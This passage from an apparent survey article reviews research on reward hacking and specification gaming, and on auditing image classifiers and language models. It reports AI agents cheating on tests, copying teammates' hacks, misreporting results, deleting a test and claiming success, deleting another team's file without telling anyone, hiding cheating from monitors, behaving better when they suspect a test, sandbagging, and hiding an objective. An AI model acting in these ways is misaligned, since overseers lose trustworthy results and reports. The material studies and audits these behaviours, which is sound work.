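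Once the model was hacking successfully in more than 2 per cent of attempts, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six tests. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program in 12 per cent of cases. The reward did not require this. As with emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, many models fit the training rewards, and this training run produced one whose misbehaviour went beyond reward hacking.

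The researchers then used what they call inoculation prompting, changing a line in the training prompt to tell the model that hacking was acceptable in these tasks. The model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules makes it more like the kind of character that breaks rules, and that permission prevents this because the hack is no longer against the rules. The method doesn't stop the hacking itself, so a developer who uses it still has to prevent the hack in ordinary use.

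In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), signs of approval had a different effect. The paper covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, whose underlying models stayed fixed. As in *ImpossibleBench*, most agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules in their instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

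Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one extra sentence, given only to the teams, stating that any program would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

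After the first round, agents could read what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same and varied the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results cheated anyway.

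The labels suggest that agents treated acceptance as permission. But a teammate's cheat also showed them a program that worked on a problem where every honest program failed, which could explain why so many agents copied cheats that the record had rejected.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, and the share of others cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those without one. Warnings from honest agents about the faulty test slowed the spread and kept the final share at 12 per cent. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In a separate experiment within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that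 had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

These experiments used one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. How often agents cheated also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

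### Does a model pursue its reward?

To write that a model "satisfies" or "fulfils" its objective can suggest that the model is trying to do so. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejected this picture of training in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). A basic form of reinforcement learning changes the parameters after each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

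The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the basic step size. The reward $r$ only scales the step. With $r = 1$, the update makes the answer more likely, and with $r = 0$, the parameters don't change. The model need not receive $r$ as an input. Turner compares reward to a chisel. It shapes the network, but the network doesn't necessarily represent reward or want more of it.

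The row that starts at zero in the earlier table shows this. A boat that never enters the lagoon will never learn to circle there, however many points are available. An agent whose goal was to earn points would go straight in if it had information about where to find them. OpenAI described its boat as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals", but the boat may only have acquired a habit of circling. The researchers could have tested this by removing the targets from the lagoon and checking whether the boat kept circling.

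Turner's objection does not change the definitions in this section, because specification gaming and reward hacking describe behaviour and its results, whatever produced them. It is a reason not to assume that a model that hacks has reward as its goal. Whether any model pursues reward is an empirical question, but language models are more likely to do so than the boat, since their training data includes a great deal about how developers train and grade them. In a transcript OpenAI published, for instance, a model choosing how to answer a survey wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation."

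Such remarks may not reflect what determines a model's behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured the effect. It defines reward-seeking as basing behaviour on what the model believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can hack out of a narrow habit without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

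The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers them} - \text{rate when the user prefers them}$$

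If the first copy uses comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points, and the model follows the grader. A model that followed the user could have a gap of $-70$, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. The grader and the user always disagree, so a model can't satisfy both. This rules out the model writing comprehensions merely because it has read a lot about them.

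Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The gaps stayed small when the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's depended on this much less.

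To check the measure, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, a weaker hacker, showed a much smaller change.

So reinforcement learning can make a model pursue what it believes its grader rewards, at least in this run. That is compatible with Turner's account of training, since reward can reinforce a tendency to think about graders if that tendency leads to higher rewards. But it undermines any confidence that models will usually end up with habits unrelated to reward. Højmark and colleagues studied an older model before its safety training, and later models may be more or less prone to this behaviour. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

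### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The finding comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

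The table gives some of the results. The figures for Claude and Grok appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
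| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This comparison between models doesn't establish that cheating has fallen over time. Google's Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they may differ in more than age. Progress has not been steady. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that cheating had seriously affected METR's evaluation of another OpenAI model a few months earlier. METR's estimate of the task length the model could complete half the time was either 11 hours or far more than 16. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it suggests that training details matter more.

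The rates also depend heavily on the test, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence about the rate on another. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and in none of Vaid's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another benchmark, on which it cheated in about 30 per cent of runs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with opportunities to skip steps, and at least one Claude model never took such an opportunity.

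Apollo Research points out in introducing its study with OpenAI that even a real fall in the rate could mean either that the models have better aims or that they have become better at working out what their grader rewards. Either change would lower the rate in a test that models recognise, but the two would lead to different behaviour when a model believes that nobody is checking.

A post by peralice reports a small experiment on this question. The experiment used one environment that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

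| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Even without the sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which suggests some improvement in its aims. But adding the sentence removed most of the remaining cheating in Fable 5.2 and hardly any in Fable 5.1, so a developer who tested the newer model in an obvious benchmark would underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even when the sentence was absent, so the 34 per cent figure could itself be too low. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

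In some runs, Fable 5.2 reported slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did. The model's account sounded honest, so peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly accused it. A grader that relied on that account would have recorded a lower rate of cheating. Training can encourage such concealment. Vaid recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models during training if a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

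*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge found that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. But cheema notes that the report gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

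Ordinary work avoids this difficulty because nobody has set it up as a test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. These sessions predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show whether those models' low scores carry over to everyday use.

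## How can an audit tell apart two models with the same accuracy?

The most direct way to tell apart two models with the same held-out accuracy is to vary something the held-out test keeps fixed. Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer, Carlini and colleagues varied whether a secret was in the training text, and D'Amour and colleagues varied the random seed. An auditor can also change the images or compress the network. Some tools try to show which parts of an image the network uses.

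Suppose a hospital has two networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. The "tube model" uses the shortcut Zech and colleagues warned about, reporting a collapse whenever it detects the chest tube used to treat one. The "lung model" bases its answer on the lung itself. The table shows how many of the hospital's 1,000 held-out X-rays each model gets right.

| X-rays | Number | Tube model right | Lung model right |
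|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 180 | 180 | 173 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| No collapse, tube for another reason | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| No collapse, no tube | 780 | 780 | 749 |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 960 |

Both models are 96 per cent accurate, but the tube model misses every patient whom nobody has treated yet.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as a check on a "contract", an explicit statement of how a model should behave. Held-out accuracy checks the contract that the model will do about as well on average on future data from the same source. The hospital also needs a contract that the model will find collapsed lungs whether or not the patient has a tube.

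A stratified test splits the existing test data by some feature and calculates the accuracy for each part. The rows of the table split the X-rays by whether they show a tube. Among untreated patients with a collapsed lung, the tube model gets 0 of 20 right and the lung model gets 19. Twenty X-rays are enough to detect a difference that large, but not to reliably distinguish a model that gets 19 right from one that gets 17. Someone also has to record which X-rays show a tube, which the ordinary test doesn't require.

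A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images with added noise or new images from a different instrument. The hospital could use 1,000 X-rays from its emergency department, taken before any treatment. The tube model would report no collapsed lung for anyone, so if 100 of these patients have one, it would still be 90 per cent accurate. The lung model would stay at about 96 per cent. The gap is only about six points even though the tube model misses every case, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that the average in a shifted test can hide such failures. The hospital should therefore also calculate the accuracy for the 100 patients with a collapse.

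A contrastive test compares a model's predictions on different versions of the same input. The auditor takes 100 X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a tube, and digitally erases the tube. The lung is still collapsed, so the prediction should stay the same. The tube model changes its prediction on all 100, while the lung model might change it on three. The test identifies the tube as the cue, and it can work without labels because a changed prediction within a pair reveals the problem. But editing can leave marks that affect a model's predictions, so the auditor should also erase patches of the same size elsewhere and check that this has little effect.

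Each of these tests requires the auditor to have already thought of chest tubes as a possible cue. Zech and colleagues found an unexpected cue by looking through their X-rays, but few people can look through a million images. Several tools are therefore designed to pick out images or regions that deserve a closer look.

### Variance of Gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, rank images by how hard they are for a network to learn. They expect the pixels that matter for an easy image to settle down during training, and those for a difficult image to keep changing. Their score, known as VoG, measures this in five steps:

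1. Save the network at $K$ points during training, called checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint $t$, calculate how much a small change to pixel $i$ would change the network's score for the image's class. This is the gradient $S_{t,i}$, averaged over the three colour channels. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pixels and so gives 1,024 gradients per checkpoint.
3. For each pixel, calculate the variance of its gradient across the checkpoints, where $\mu_i$ is the mean:

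$$v_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(S_{t,i}-\mu_i\right)^2$$

4. Average $v_i$ over all the pixels to get one number for the image.
5. Subtract the average for the image's class and divide by the standard deviation within that class.

For example, an image might have only two pixels, with gradients measured at three checkpoints. If the first pixel's gradient is 0.2 every time, its variance is 0. If the second pixel's gradient goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, its variance is $(0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3 \approx 0.107$. The image's average variance is then about 0.053. If images of the same class average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the final score is about 2.3, so this image is unusually difficult for its class.

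On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, test error rose with the score and was highest for the top-scoring tenth of images. The trend was stronger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Low-scoring images tended to show one centred object against a plain background, while high-scoring ones had cluttered backgrounds, extreme close-ups or odd angles. In the first three passes through the data, however, high-scoring images had fewer errors than low-scoring ones.

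The ranking was also stable. Five CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights had similar error rates at each point in the ranking, and the scores of individual images hardly changed between ten starting points. Three checkpoints were enough to compute the ranking. This stability makes VoG a more trustworthy description of the data, but it limits what we can learn from the score about a particular copy. If two copies rank the images in almost the same order, we can't use the ranking to tell which of them fails on pixelated photographs.

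Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether VoG picks out memorised examples. They shuffled the labels on 20 per cent of the training images and trained a network until it fitted every label, which it could do only by memorising the wrong ones.

| Data set | Average score, shuffled labels | Average score, other images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 (standard deviation 0.75) | 0.62 (0.54) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 (0.71) | 0.54 (0.46) |

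The differences are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with 50,000 images, but the two groups overlap heavily. If the CIFAR-10 scores followed bell curves, a random image with a shuffled label would outrank a random image without one only about 60 per cent of the time. The score would be more useful at the top of the ranking, because scores for images with shuffled labels also vary more. On the same assumption, about 6 per cent of those images would score above 2, compared with 0.5 per cent of the others.

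VoG can also work without labels, using the gradient for the class that the network predicts. This is useful when nobody knows in advance which features to label, or when labels such as a person's race are expensive or intrusive to collect. On ImageNet, the tenth of images with the highest scores still had the highest error rate. VoG was less effective on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures of things outside ImageNet's categories that networks confidently misclassify. The highest-scoring quarter contained 30 per cent of these pictures and the lowest quarter 24 per cent, compared with 25 per cent each in an even spread.

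### Easy images can hide a shortcut

An image that fits a shortcut is easy to learn. Early in training, the CIFAR-100 apples with the lowest scores were disproportionately red, which suggests that the network was recognising them partly by colour. Someone who looked only at the most difficult apples would see green ones and odd close-ups, and would have to work out what the easy ones had in common.

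For the tube model, VoG would probably give low scores to the 960 X-rays where the tube matches the diagnosis and high scores to the 40 where it doesn't. A radiologist might notice that those 40 show untreated patients or patients who have a tube for another reason. If every patient in the data with a collapsed lung had a tube and no other patient did, there would be no exceptions, and the ranking would not reveal the problem.

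Exceptions are also easy to confuse with mistakes in the data. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, point out that where examples are few and their labels conflict, the data alone may not show which labels are wrong. If 99 per cent of patients with a certain X-ray are healthy, it is debatable, even with perfect knowledge, whether a correct record of an ill patient counts as mislabelled. Many data-cleaning methods give each example a trust score, and developers often delete the examples with the lowest scores. If the hospital deleted the 40 exceptions as probable errors, the tube model would be 100 per cent accurate on the remaining X-rays, and the lung model would look worse.

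### Images that pruning changes

Pruning shrinks a network by setting many of its weights to zero, often with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues used pruning to find difficult images. They trained a group of pruned networks and a group of unpruned ones, then compared each group's most common prediction for each image. They used the term "pruning-identified exemplars" for the images where these predictions differed.

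Comparing pruned and unpruned networks requires many of each, because individual networks differ even without pruning, as D'Amour's retrained copies did. If 27 of 30 unpruned networks classify a picture as a bus and 22 of 30 pruned networks classify it as a lorry, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change. Suppose that, on 10,000 test images, the usual answer from a population of pruned models is newly wrong for 120 images and newly right for 100. Accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, but at least 220 answers have changed. Hooker and her co-authors found that the images whose usual answer changed after pruning were more often atypical or noisy, and were much harder for both people and networks to classify. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports that overall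 accuracy hides disproportionately high errors on a small subset of examples, which often involve under-represented features.

Agarwal and colleagues note that comparing pruned and unpruned networks requires training many of them, whereas VoG uses checkpoints that developers usually save anyway. The comparison does test the models more directly, because it shows which inputs two versions with nearly equal accuracy classify differently. But it can't find a shortcut that both kinds of network share. If they all rely on chest tubes, they will all misclassify the X-ray of an untreated patient, and the comparison will show no difference.

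### Two horse classifiers and a copyright tag

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, gives every pixel a number for its importance to one answer. The simplest kind uses the same gradients as VoG, but for a single finished network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the pixels. It works backwards from the output one layer at a time, and each neuron passes its share back in proportion to what its inputs contributed:

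$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is input $i$'s contribution to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the original output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, with a deep neural network. They measured average precision, which is 100 if a model ranks every picture that contains an object above every picture that doesn't.

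| Category | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Aeroplane | 79.1 | 88.1 |
| Bird | 45.9 | 80.8 |
| Dog | 42.3 | 76.2 |

Someone who compared these scores would investigate the birds and dogs. The two models' scores for horses were statistically indistinguishable, but the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's maps often highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag there, from the same online collection. Researchers had used these pictures as a standard test for years without noticing the tags.

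Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. The map had highlighted the tag, and this contrastive test showed that the tag changed the Fisher vector model's answer.

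The same method can expose specification gaming. One agent learned to play a pinball video game better than people, but its maps highlighted the flippers less as training went on. The agent was nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch, although a real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few hard nudges.

### Grouping the maps

Inspecting thousands of maps one by one takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. It shrinks the maps to the same small size, such as $20 \times 20$, links each map to the most similar ones, and searches for groups with few links between them. A person then inspects a few examples from each group.

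SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. One showed a horse and rider, one showed hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition, and two showed the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. Grouping the pictures themselves did not separate out the tag, because it covers very few pixels.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the apparently sound neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had filled the gaps at the edges of its training images by repeating the border pixels. In images of aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the gaps were filled strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the shortcut.

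SpRAy has an advantage over the stress tests because it needs no list of suspected cues. But a person still has to recognise that a group of maps is suspicious. A highlighted corner tag is obviously odd, but maps that highlight the chest could mean that the model uses either the lung or the tube in front of it.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it reveals nothing about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output.

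The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a saliency map that explains what the trained network learned should change. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, even when all the weights were random.

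In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks fitted more than 95 per cent of their training data but did no better than chance on new images. On a picture of a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Some other methods gave mixed results. When the researchers multiplied the gradient by the pixel values, for example, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values changed completely. In some simple networks, one version of Lapuschkin's method is equivalent to this multiplication. His conclusion about the copyright tag is still sound because the edited pictures also support it.

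*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images and the task. Its test images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. When an image contains a single object, a good map and an outline may look alike, so failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless. A method can also pass the test and be inaccurate, because its map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the original test as a basic check, for example on the maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

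### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

The copyright tag was easy to recognise once someone had seen it on a map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

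They used a contrastive test to check whether a network had learned the cue. They added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the cue. They classified a network as using the shortcut if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

Attribution maps of tagged images usually highlighted the tag when a network used it, but they also highlighted it when a network ignored it. The table shows how closely gradient maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

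| Task | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the false alarm was closer to the ideal map than the true alarm was, so an auditor who saw a bright patch over the tag could not conclude that the network used the tag. If the images contained no tag, the maps did not reveal the shortcut. Every attribution method performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

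The study covered two other kinds of explanation. A concept test called TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a feature, such as stripes, that the auditor illustrates with examples. It found the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them and gave fewer false alarms, but it can't test for a concept that nobody has thought of. The other kind ranks the training images by their influence on an answer.

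Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median rating for networks that used a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the predictions | 4 | 4 |
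| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who saw the concept test clearly rejected the faulty networks, and only when they had been warned. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting shortcuts that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues also showed people one explanation at a time, and the aeroplane case suggests that grouping many maps can reveal patterns that individual maps don't.

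### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still mostly plant a known cue and check whether a tool finds it, but they measure the result more carefully. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) links a wrong answer to particular pixels in the training images. The researchers used a small patch that networks could learn to associate with dogs, so that they would mistake a ship with the patch for a dog. They measured what share of the most important 10% of pixels lay inside the patch, and this share rose as the patch became more common in the training data. This is encouraging because a developer can trace an error back to the images that caused it. However, a visible patch in a fixed place is the kind of cue that Adebayo and colleagues found easiest to detect.

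*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) addresses a different weakness. Most studies judge maps one image at a time and have no statistical test for the whole data set. The paper's method, OSCAR, compares three networks. For the hospital, these would be the network under audit, a network trained to detect chest tubes, and a reference network trained to detect collapsed lungs on data where tubes are about equally common in patients with and without a collapse. OSCAR divides the images into squares and ranks the squares by their importance to each network.

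The audited network and the tube detector might agree simply because both look at the chest, as the reference network also does. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes whatever the reference network's ranking can explain. If $r_{AT}$ is the correlation between the audited network and the tube detector, and $r_{AR}$ and $r_{TR}$ are their correlations with the reference network, the result is

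$$\frac{r_{AT} - r_{AR}\,r_{TR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AR}^2)(1-r_{TR}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{AR}$ and $r_{TR}$ are both 0.5. If $r_{AT}$ is 0.25, the partial correlation is 0, and the shared focus on the chest explains all the agreement. If $r_{AT}$ is 0.6, the partial correlation is $0.35/0.75 \approx 0.47$, which suggests that the audited network uses regions associated with the tube.

OSCAR combines the rankings across the data set, so it can merge shortcuts that appear in different places. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, instead make the comparison for each image and then group the results, much as SpRAy does. They tested this on five data sets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, with two types of network. One data set often contained several shortcut patterns with different error rates. The groups helped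 them find subsets that contained a large proportion of a network's errors, so a person with limited time could check those images first.

Achara and colleagues also masked the regions they had found to support the intended task, which made the networks much less accurate. This suggests that the maps had identified something the networks used. Weakening the shortcut regions while strengthening the task regions inside a network generally reduced the performance gaps between groups of images, without retraining.

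Both methods require the auditor to name the suspected attribute and label enough images to train the extra networks. The hospital could use these methods to check for chest tubes, but only once someone suspected the tubes, perhaps after seeing X-rays of untreated patients among the most difficult ones.

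## Can an audit find what a language model has learned to pursue?

The hospital's network only has to report whether a lung has collapsed. Once someone suspects that it relies on chest tubes, a hundred edited X-rays can show whether it does. A language model can write almost anything, and no set of test questions covers more than a small part of what people will ask it. The model may also behave well for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. As long as users are right, a model that agrees with them only when they are right behaves identically to one that always agrees because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

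An auditor therefore wants to know what a model has learned to pursue. Turner's argument about reward is a reason not to read too much into the word "pursue", but the word has a modest meaning that auditors can test. A model pursues something if a single aim predicts what it does in situations its training did not cover. If one aim lies behind fifty of a model's habits, an auditor has reason to expect a fifty-first that serves the same aim, which would not be true if the fifty were unrelated.

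### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this problem into a game. They gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams who knew nothing about it to find out what was wrong. The objective concerned reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers often use a reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a language model can exploit any bias in that score.

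Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training:

1. The model learned from invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models like chocolate in recipes, film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote.
2. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit these biases, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. They left five biases out of this stage.
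3. They trained it to resist questions about its objective. One of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective also served it.

The model exploited the five biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had only been trained on text describing how reward models favoured them. This is the evidence that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than just a list of habits.

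Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

The successful teams searched the training data, ran behavioural tests and used sparse autoencoders. Searching the data is the most direct method. Someone who notices chocolate in a recipe for rice can search the training text for chocolate and find a document that explains it. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activity into features, and researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it.

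The model was trained to conceal its biases only when writing as the assistant, so behavioural tests can get around this training. If an auditor has the model write the user's next message, that message may reveal the biases. Marks and colleagues found information about them in 1.2 per cent of such messages, and in 11.4 per cent of samples in which the model continued a third-person text about the assistant.

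Both tricks depend on details of the training, and they almost never worked when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents contained a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias. But the feature also responded to chemistry, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have led a team to the objective.

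### Automated auditors

Researchers can measure how often a language-model agent solves such a game because the agent can start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents. One of them, an investigator with chat, data-search and interpretability tools, solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to an early guess, but the rate rose to 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings.

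The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it 88 per cent of the time. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many transcripts it marked as suspicious. Anthropic had also used the Marks game to develop the investigator, so its success rate may overstate its ability.

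Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, lets auditors run this kind of broad search routinely. One model plays the users and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the model being audited, and another scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

How well an audit works depends heavily on whether the model hides its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent cleared two benign models and identified three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal anything.

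In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors the harder task of finding models that deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors couldn't reliably tell these models from benign ones, because they imitated weaker models well. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

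### Tools that work and tools that help

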